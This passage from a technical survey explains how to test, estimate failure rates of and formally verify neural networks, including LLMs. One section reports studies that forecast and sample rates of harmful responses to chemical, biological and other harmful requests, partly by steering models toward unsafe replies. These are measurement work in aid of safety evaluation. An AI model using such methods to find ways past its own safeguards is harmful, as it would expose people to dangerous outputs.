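| Surprise coverage (MDSA, per class) | 50.7 | 50.6 | 61.4 | 52.7 | 13.8 |
| DeepGini | 88.7 | 50.3 | 85.1 | 75.8 | 6.3 |
| Margin | 88.8 | 50.4 | 85.0 | 75.8 | 5.8 |
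| DuFP | 90.9 | 65.8 | 86.3 | 76.5 | 1.2 |

Ranking by coverage did worst overall, which fits the weak link that earlier studies found between coverage and faults. The surprise methods did little better, but Li and colleagues had converted the surprise scores into coverage before ranking, so their result is weak evidence about how well ranking inputs directly by surprise works.

The simple uncertainty scores beat most of the newer and more complicated methods. FAST had an average rank of 8.3, slightly behind DeepGini, even though one of FAST's developers took part in the comparison. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 settings. It combines a score for inputs that lie between two classes with one for inputs unlike the training data, so it can catch some confident errors. Other teams have yet to test DuFP under conditions its developers didn't choose.

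DeepGini did no better than a random order on adversarial photographs of house numbers. Many image attacks keep raising the loss after the predicted label has changed, which can make the classifier confident in its mistake. Text attacks usually stop as soon as the label changes, which may be why DeepGini still worked fairly well on adversarial news articles. It also scored 84.3 on adversarial images from a subset of ImageNet, which is possible only if the classifier got fewer than a third of the images wrong. Half the images had been attacked, so many of the attacks must have failed.

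### Seven signals on language models for code

Most research on test selection used image classifiers. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated it on language models that classify code. They tested the seven signals defined above: confidence, entropy, margin, DeepGini and the three kinds of surprise adequacy. They used three tasks:

| Task | Test examples | Models |
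|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing | 415,416 | 3 |
| Decide whether a piece of C code has a security vulnerability | 2,732 | 5 |
| Identify maintenance problems that developers have admitted in Java code | 1,255 | 9 |

Developers had already fine-tuned each of the 17 models for its task, starting from 12 base models that included CodeBERT and the 7-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA. Asgari and colleagues combined the signals with 12 ways of choosing inputs and added simple random sampling as a baseline. They repeated each combination 30 times at several budgets and reported detailed results for 200 labels.

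DeepEST, an existing method, concentrates on inputs that resemble risky ones it has already selected. KCenterHT, which the researchers adapted from survey statistics, divides the inputs into groups with similar scores, samples at random within each group, and weights the results by group size. The table gives the typical error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, and the number of failures among the 200 labelled inputs.

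| Method | Matching code: error | Failures | Maintenance problems: error | Failures | Vulnerabilities: error | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.5 | 41 | 3.4 | 80 | 3.4 | 77 |
| KCenterHT with LSA | 2.0 | 39 | 2.5 | 80 | 3.0 | 77 |
| DeepEST with confidence | 5.6 | 76 | 8.2 | 102 | 8.5 | 95 |

DeepEST found more failures in every task but gave much worse estimates of accuracy. KCenterHT gave the best estimates of the three and found about as many failures as random sampling. Its advantage over random sampling is useful but not large. In the code-matching task, a tester would need about 310 randomly chosen labels to estimate accuracy as precisely as KCenterHT does with 200.

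Asgari and colleagues compared their results mainly with DeepSample, a large study of image classifiers by Guerriero and colleagues:

| Earlier finding on images | Result on code |
|---|---|
| DeepEST and a method called RHC-Sampling find many failures | Held overall, but another method found the most maintenance problems |
| Confidence is the best signal for finding failures | Held, with margin equally good |
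| Choosing inputs in proportion to their score also finds many failures | Only slightly better than random sampling |
| DSA is the best signal for estimating accuracy | Did not hold across budgets, where LSA and MDSA ranked highest |
| Random sampling is often among the best methods for estimating accuracy | Did not hold, because KCenterHT and a similar method did better |

The methods for finding failures therefore carried over better than the advice on estimating accuracy. But every model in the study returned labels with probabilities, as an image classifier does, and none wrote code. Asgari and colleagues note that the signals have no direct equivalent for a long generated answer.

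### Estimating the accuracy of written answers

Active testing means choosing a small, informative set of inputs to label and using it to estimate performance on the whole set. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write their answers, and uses a smaller, cheaper model, called the surrogate, to decide which questions to label.

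They first selected questions by token entropy, which measures the surrogate's uncertainty about each token, averaged over its answer. The resulting estimates were no better than those from uniform sampling, in which every question is equally likely to be chosen. One reason is that token entropy mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. Language models also tend to be overconfident, so most answers had similarly low entropy. The surrogate was also often confident about questions on which the larger model was not.

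Semantic entropy measures how much the surrogate's answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. The surrogate answers a question ten times, and the tester groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If all ten answers about returning a jacket give a 30-day limit in different words, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If five give 30 days and five give 14, the entropy is 0.69.

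Replacing token entropy with semantic entropy was not enough. The original method gives each labelled question a weight that grows as its chance of selection falls. It rarely selects questions that are easy for the surrogate, so when one is selected and the larger model gets it wrong, the mistake gets a very large weight and can distort the whole estimate.

Liu and colleagues therefore used semantic entropy only to sort the questions into five groups. Their method samples uniformly within each group, so a single question can't dominate the result. If group h contains N_h of the N questions and the labelled ones have an average error of e_h, the estimate is

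Σ N_h e_h / N.

The remaining choice is how many labels each group gets. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics, makes the number proportional to N_h σ_h, where σ_h is the standard deviation of the errors in the group. Suppose a model fails on 2 per cent of easy questions, which make up 80 per cent of a large set, and on half of the hard ones. With 100 labels, the typical error of the estimate is:

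| Method | Easy questions labelled | Hard questions labelled | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | about 80 | about 20 | 3.2 points |
| Groups labelled in proportion to size | 80 | 20 | 2.6 points |
| Neyman allocation | 53 | 47 | 2.1 points |

Nobody knows σ_h before labelling, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from how often the surrogate's ten answers agreed. They tested the method on four benchmarks with models including GPT-5.4, and it needed 15 to 28 per cent fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, it needed 22 labels where uniform sampling needed 30.

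Small differences between versions of the method mean little. In one experiment with 100 labels, the method beat an allocation based on the true standard deviations, most likely by chance, since that allocation should be the best possible. Grouping answers by meaning was easy because all the benchmarks had answers that a program could extract and compare. For the shop's assistant, the tester would need a reliable way to decide whether two free-form replies mean the same thing. Even a precise estimate describes only the set that the tester sampled from, so it applies to next month's customers only if they ask similar questions.

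### What 3,000 runs without a failure show

Suppose a tester runs a system 3,000 times and sees no failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For n runs without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. One failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

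The calculation is the same for photographs, conversations and episodes of driving, but it makes three assumptions. First, the runs must be independent. If the tester used 300 questions with ten near-identical paraphrases of each, the bound could be closer to 1 per cent than 0.1. Second, the oracle must catch every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent. Third, the test inputs must come from the same mix of situations as future use, so a bound from tests on dry roads doesn't apply to driving on ice.

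Even a valid bound may be too weak. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a shop with 10,000 conversations a day could have ten failures daily. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that will accept at most one crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to show this with 95 per cent confidence.

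### Correcting for tests chosen to find failures

A tester can see more failures by choosing difficult situations, but the share of tests that fail is then far higher than the failure rate in ordinary use. The crash counts from fuzzing have the same problem. Importance sampling corrects for it by giving less weight to situations that the tester selected more often than they occur:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [P(xₜ) / Q(xₜ)] × c(xₜ).

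Here P(x) is the probability of situation x in ordinary use, Q(x) is the probability that the tester selects it, and c(x) is 1 if the system fails in x and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average because the Q(x) in the weight cancels the probability of selecting x.

Suppose 1 per cent of drives are on ice, but a tester runs 500 tests on ice and 500 on dry roads:

| | Ice | Dry |
|---|---|---|
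| Share of ordinary drives | 1% | 99% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Crashes | 50 | 0 |

The policy crashed in 5 per cent of the tests, but the weighted estimate of its crash rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. A single crash on a dry road would have raised that estimate to 0.3 per cent. Unequal weights like these made the estimates unreliable in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The true rate could also be higher than 0.1 per cent, because 500 dry runs without a crash are consistent with a dry crash rate of up to 0.6 per cent.

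To use the formula, the tester has to know P and Q, and Q must be above zero wherever the system might fail. Many fuzzers choose each test based on the results of earlier ones and don't record a usable Q. The estimate also assumes P stays the same. If ice became five times as common, the tester could recalculate the rate with new weights, as long as the policy still crashed in 10 per cent of icy drives.

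### Rare failures in reinforcement learning

Importance sampling works best when the tester already knows roughly where failures occur. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay standing. The final policy, trained for 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a random test of 300,000 episodes would have had about a 6.5 per cent chance of finding no falls.

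They solved this by learning from the same policy earlier in training, when it was weaker and fell more often. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x, then selected each start with probability proportional to P(x)√f(x). The square root keeps the search from becoming too narrow. If two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to lead to a fall, the method selects that one only ten times as often.

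They also tested a policy that drove a simulated car round randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. These are the numbers of episodes each method needed:

| Task | Goal | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure (median policy) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving | Estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Find one failure (median policy) | 110,000 | 33 |
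| Humanoid | Estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The estimates had to fall within a factor of 3 of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. The predictor helped much more with finding a failure than with estimating the rate, because an estimate has to account for every weakness, not just the first one found.

The method assumes that the final policy fails in much the same situations as its weaker versions. If training removes the old weaknesses but creates a new one, the predictor may direct tests away from it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the number of episodes. The estimate also assumes future tracks will come from the same generator as the test tracks.

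Engineers have other ways to simulate rare events when they can measure how close a run came to failing. In subset simulation, a tester might find that 10 per cent of drives come within 5 metres of another vehicle, 10 per cent of those come within 2 metres, and 10 per cent of those end in a collision. The tester can multiply these three rates to get a crash rate of 0.1 per cent without waiting for a crash in an ordinary run. Uesato and colleagues could not use this approach because they recorded only whether each run had failed.

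### Rare outputs from language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) applied these ideas to text in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They credit Webb and colleagues (2019) with studying a similar problem, how often a random input would make an image classifier fail.

The researchers used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight artificial sources of text, such as random English words. For each source, they tried to estimate how often the model would predict a particular token next. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times. The methods under test had the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, in which random sampling would probably never produce the token.

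One approach, importance sampling, used gradients to select inputs that were more likely to produce the token. The other measured the model's internal outputs on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to rare values. Both beat random sampling, and importance sampling generally did better. Unlike extrapolation, however, importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the token, so it may fail when such inputs are very hard to find. It also needs a known probability for every input. Wu and Hilton could calculate these probabilities because they chose each token independently, but nobody can write a formula for the probability of what customers will type.

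In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for a formula by sampling queries and extrapolating from the riskiest ones. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful response. The highest probabilities grew in a regular pattern with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the probability that one query in n exceeds, then log(−log Q(n)) falls roughly in a straight line as log n rises.

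Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

The method was tested on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

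These forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model's replies. They also tested the forecasts on at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas a popular model receives billions.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked at the other source of rare failures, the randomness in a model's replies to a single query. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests and compared one reply at the least random setting with 10,000 ordinary replies:

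| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the replies, and even rare mistakes by the judge could inflate the last column. If it flagged one in 10,000 safe replies as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful reply would still appear to give one for about 63 per cent of requests. Olmo's result suggests the judge was usually more accurate than that, but its error rate may differ between models.

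Taking 10,000 samples for every request is slow, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling here too. They altered the model's internal outputs to make harmful replies more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Testers can calculate both probabilities exactly, which is rarely possible for events on roads or customers' behavior. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals.

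Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. To predict the risk from new requests, they extrapolated from estimates for many earlier ones, much as Jones and colleagues had done. Both methods have to assume that the new requests will resemble the old ones.

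## Proving that no input in a set causes a failure

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a set. For those inputs, the guarantee doesn't depend on future inputs resembling the ones testers sampled, as every estimate of a failure rate does. The hard parts are finding a proof in reasonable time and choosing a set of inputs that matters in practice.

### A condition on inputs and a condition on outputs

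A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to prove that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

For the sign classifier, X might contain every image within 2/255 of a particular photograph, and Y every output in which "stop" scores highest. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y every output that advises a turn.

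Many verifiers first run an attack such as PGD, since one counterexample is enough to disprove the property. If the attack finds none, they try to prove that no counterexample exists. If they run out of time, the property remains undecided.

### Interval arithmetic on a small network

Take a network with two inputs and two neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

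h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output = h₂ − h₁.

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and the tester wants to prove that the output is always above 0.1. Interval arithmetic follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

1. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h₁ lies in [0.1, 0.5].
2. x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and at most 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so h₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9].
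3. The output is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The interval [0, 0.8] includes values below 0.1, so the proof fails even though the property is true. Both neurons always receive positive numbers here, so the output equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The lower bound from interval arithmetic is too low because it uses x₁ = 0.4 to make h₁ small and x₁ = 0.6 to make h₂ large, and x₁ can't have both values at once.

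A property proved this way is still true, because the interval contains every output the network can produce, but a failed proof doesn't show that the property is false. Each layer widens the intervals further, so in a deep network they often become too loose to prove anything.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Linear bounds reduce the problem by keeping formulas instead of pairs of numbers. In the example, the verifier records that h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂, subtracts one formula from the other, and gets the exact range.

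ReLU is harder to handle when its input can be either negative or positive. Suppose x₂ can go up to 0.5, so that z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.5. No single straight line equals ReLU(z) over that range, but the line through its two end points is never below it:

h₁ ≤ (5/6) × (z + 0.1).

Substituting this into h₂ − h₁ gives an output of at least (1/6)x₁ + (11/6)x₂ − 1/12. This lower bound is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.167, so the verifier has proved that the output stays above 0.1. The true minimum is 0.2, so the output also stays above 0.18, but the verifier cannot yet prove this.

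Branch and bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem into cases. If z is at least 0, then h₁ = z and the output is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If z is negative, then h₁ = 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. The output is above 0.18 in both cases, which completes the proof. With 30 such neurons, there could be over a billion cases, though a good verifier proves most of them in large groups.

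A verifier can also split the input ranges into smaller parts. In the original example, the lower bound from interval arithmetic is 0.2 minus the width of the range of x₁. Cutting that range into four equal parts raises the bound from 0 to 0.15, which is enough to prove the property. Splitting works well when there are only a few inputs, but for a small colour image with 3,072 values, cutting every range in half once would create more than 10^924 cases.

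### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks. Each instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for each instance where it gave a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

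α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, won the 2026 round. It had also won the previous round, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94 per cent. Its developers proposed seven of that year's 24 benchmarks, but all the benchmarks were public and the participants voted on which to include.

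Grouping its results by the organisers' categories of network gives these shares:

| Type of network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,662 | 43.4% | 54.9% | 1.7% |
| Convolutional | 1,087 | 68.6% | 22.0% | 9.4% |
| More complex, including transformers | 624 | 82.4% | 5.0% | 12.7% |

A solved instance is not necessarily good news about the network, since more than half of the properties of fully connected networks turned out to be false. In the last row, 77 of the 79 unsolved instances involved vision transformers. Individual benchmarks differ much more than these groups:

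| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% of 186 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 100% of 1,080 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% of 18 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% of 200 |
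| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 80% of 45 |

The traffic-sign networks use weights of only +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The properties allowed each pixel to change by 1 to 15 brightness levels, and no tool in the competition proved any of them.

The vision transformers have only two or three layers. Their developers had removed photographs for which a strong attack found a counterexample or simple linear bounds gave a proof, so the 61.5 per cent score is for the harder cases. Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200. That result needs checking, because removing the known counterexamples also removed most of the cases that would expose a false proof, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

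A comparison with SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple runs an attack and then calculates linear bounds without splitting any cases. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, while α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, proved 139.

### Why size alone does not set the difficulty

VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 instance. Part of the explanation is the size of the VGG16 input sets, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. If only one pixel changes slightly, most neurons receive almost the same input and stay on the same side of zero, so the verifier has few cases to split. The verifier also had more time for VGG16, an average of 20 minutes per instance (six hours for 18 instances), compared with 100 seconds for each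 vision transformer instance.

How hard a property is to prove often depends more on the number of neurons that can switch between zero and positive than on the total number of neurons. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more neurons that can switch, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Transformers have an additional problem because their attention layers multiply uncertain numbers together. Suppose a layer multiplies q by itself, where q lies between −1 and 1. The true result lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derived adjustable bounds for transformers and used them to prove many instances that earlier methods could not. The improvement was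 larger for deeper networks.

Memory limits the size of network that standard tools can verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that the weights and the coefficients of the bounds must fit on one graphics processor in these tools. To split the work across several processors, they adapted methods used to train large models, which they describe in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

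Training can also make a network easier to verify. For one benchmark in the competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with this aim and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Limit on each pixel | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Ordinary | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
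| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Ordinary | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The networks trained for the larger limit left fewer images undecided, even though the input sets were larger. Because some images remain undecided at 2/255, either the ordinary network or the wide network could be more robust at that limit. The ordinary network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent, and the wide network's is between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent.

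Proved accuracy is still much lower than accuracy measured under attack. At 8/255, the best RobustBench classifier's accuracy under attack is about twice the proved figure here. Most of the gap probably comes from the networks themselves, since those trained for provable robustness label only 57 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 94 per cent for the RobustBench model.

### Errors in the verifiers

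Verifiers can have bugs. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one wrong answer, NeuralSAT for 94 and Agate for 955. Agate's developer traced part of the problem to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Rounding is another source of error. The mathematics usually assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so a property that holds by a tiny margin on paper can fail on a processor.

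False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. Two benchmarks therefore use properties with known or deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope that future tools will have to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

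Such checks may become more important as AI writes more verification software. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was written mostly with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 over two months. It solved 3,108 of the regular instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties.

### Choosing a set of inputs that matters

A proof covers exactly the inputs in the set, which may be a very small part of what the system will encounter. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the set contains the images a camera would capture if it moved slightly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark puts an image generator in front of a digit classifier, so a small set of generator settings produces a realistic range of slanted digits. The proof then covers larger visible changes, but only those the generator can draw.

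For text, nobody has a definition of "same meaning" that a verifier could use to define the set X. One substitute is to list permitted synonyms for each word. With ten synonyms for every word in a 20-word sentence, the set contains 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, sentences. A verifier can cover them all at once by drawing a box around the numerical representations of each word and its synonyms, then calculating bounds as it would for pixels. This method doesn't cover paraphrases that change the structure of the sentence, and a synonym that fits one context may be wrong in another.

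The safeNLP benchmark works with whole sentences. Its developers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and trained two small networks to classify these lists. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. To build X, they generated misspelled, reworded and paraphrased versions of a sentence and took the smallest box that contained the lists for all these versions.

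A proof for such a box covers every generated version, but a new paraphrase could fall outside it. The box can also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning, so the 662 counterexamples can't be counted as 662 misclassified sentences. The proof also leaves out the language model that produced the lists, and that model is by far the larger part of the system.

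Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried a tighter shape than a box. They took five paraphrases of equal length and built a region around the points between them. In BERT-tiny, a small language model, this region was up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual input sets and revealed differences between two parts of the model that did not appear with the smaller sets. They used the region to study the model's internal attention. It still contains mixtures of sentences that nobody could write.

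### Policies need a model of the environment

The ACAS Xu proofs show that the network recommends a suitable turn in a given range of situations, but not that two aircraft following its successive recommendations will stay apart. Proving that also requires a model of how the aircraft move. Verifying a policy together with its environment is called closed-loop verification.

Reachability analysis can prove that no input in a set causes a failure by calculating every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. Suppose a car starts up to 0.4 metres from the centre of its lane. At each step, the policy steers halfway back to the centre, and wind can push the car up to 0.1 metres either way. After one step the car is at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3 metres from the centre. Since this range lies inside the starting range, the same argument applies at every later step, and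 the car never gets more than 0.4 metres from the centre.

Plain interval arithmetic would miss this because it treats the car's position and the steering correction as unrelated. Its bounds would allow the car to be 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 metres away after one step and 1.8 metres after three. As in the small network, the verifier has to track how the quantities depend on each other.

If the policy is a neural network, we can't assume that it steers exactly halfway back. Bounds on the network might show that it always corrects between 40 and 60 per cent of the offset, which leaves at most 60 per cent. After a step, the car is then at most 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.34 metres away. This is inside the starting range, so the proof still works.

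A stability proof shows that the system moves towards a target state. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the car without wind, the squared distance from the centre is such a function, because each step halves the distance and so divides its square by four. For more complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function and check it with a verifier.

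The competition included such a problem for a drone with six state variables. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. Another benchmark tested whether trained safety functions keep a system inside its safe region from every state they accept. α,β-CROWN proved 6 of its 12 instances and found counterexamples for the other 6. These problems had between two and six state variables, far fewer than a traffic scene has.

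The proofs also depend on the model of the environment. In the drone benchmark, this model is a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, and any error in it could invalidate the guarantee for a real drone. Verifying a policy that uses a camera also requires a model of what the camera would see. One benchmark, for an aircraft moving along a taxiway, connects an image generator to the controller, so the verifier works with the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that control the appearance of the scene. All the leading tools solved its 60 instances, but the result applies to a real runway only if the generator's images resemble what the camera sees there.

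Some researchers measure how wrong a model can be before the guarantee fails. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the error in the model of a policy's sensors can be while the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen level. The method still requires an explicit model of everything else.

### Randomized smoothing

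Bound propagation has to follow every operation in a network, which becomes impractical for very large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of each image, adds random noise to each copy, runs the original classifier on them, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p_B the share that get the next most common. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image within a straight-line distance of

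R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula assumes the worst possible classifier with those shares, which separates the two labels with a flat boundary. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the original image, or 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. An attacker who moves the image that far straight towards the boundary produces a tied vote. Any other classifier with the same shares is at least as hard to fool.

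If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 allows a large change to one value or a small change to all of them. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each can move by about 3/255.

Testers cannot calculate p_A exactly, so they estimate it from samples and use a lower confidence bound, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, testers can be 95 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 1.37. With 100,000 copies the radius rises only to 2.01, so a large radius takes many runs.

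Smoothing needs no access to the weights, so it works for a classifier of any size. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which the noise can make less accurate. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which studies policies that guide several agents to their destinations, reports that smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate to about 65 per cent when there was no attack. The paper therefore recommends deploying the policy without smoothing, so the certificate doesn't cover the policy in use.

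### Smoothing text by hiding words

Adding a small random number to a word makes no sense, so methods for text replace words with random synonyms or hide some of them. Suppose a classifier sees only 5 randomly chosen words of a 20-word message, and the smoothed classifier takes a vote over many such choices. If an attacker changes 2 words, the chance that neither is among the 5 visible ones is

(15/20) × (14/19) = 55 per cent.

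The attack can therefore affect at most 45 per cent of the votes. If the correct label had 95 per cent of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least 50.3 per cent and still wins. With 3 changed words, the attack can affect 60 per cent of the votes, and the guarantee no longer holds.

This certificate covers every change of two words, including those that reverse the meaning. That suits a spam filter, since changing two words shouldn't let a spammer escape detection, but it doesn't suit a model that answers customers. Allowing only synonyms from a list avoids most of these reversals, but the guarantee then covers only the words on the list. The classifier also has to work with three quarters of the message hidden.

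### Opponents that adapt at each step

Smoothing a policy means adding random noise to each observation before the policy chooses an action. The proof used for images doesn't carry over directly, because an attacker can watch how the policy responds to the noise at one step and use that to choose how to alter the next observation. The combined effect of noise and attack over a whole run then doesn't follow the simple distribution that the proof requires.

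Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem for attackers with a fixed total budget. They proved that, for the purpose of the guarantee, an adapting attacker is no more dangerous than one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. If the smoothed policy reaches a chosen reward with probability p when nobody attacks, then under attack it still does so with a probability of at least

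Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where B is the budget, measured as a straight-line distance over all the observations in the run. With p = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and B = 0.4, the guaranteed probability is 0.80.

The budget covers the whole run, so the change allowed at each step shrinks as runs get longer. An attacker who spreads a budget of 0.4 evenly over 200 steps can change each observation by only about 0.03. An image certificate of the same size would allow the full 0.4 for every image.

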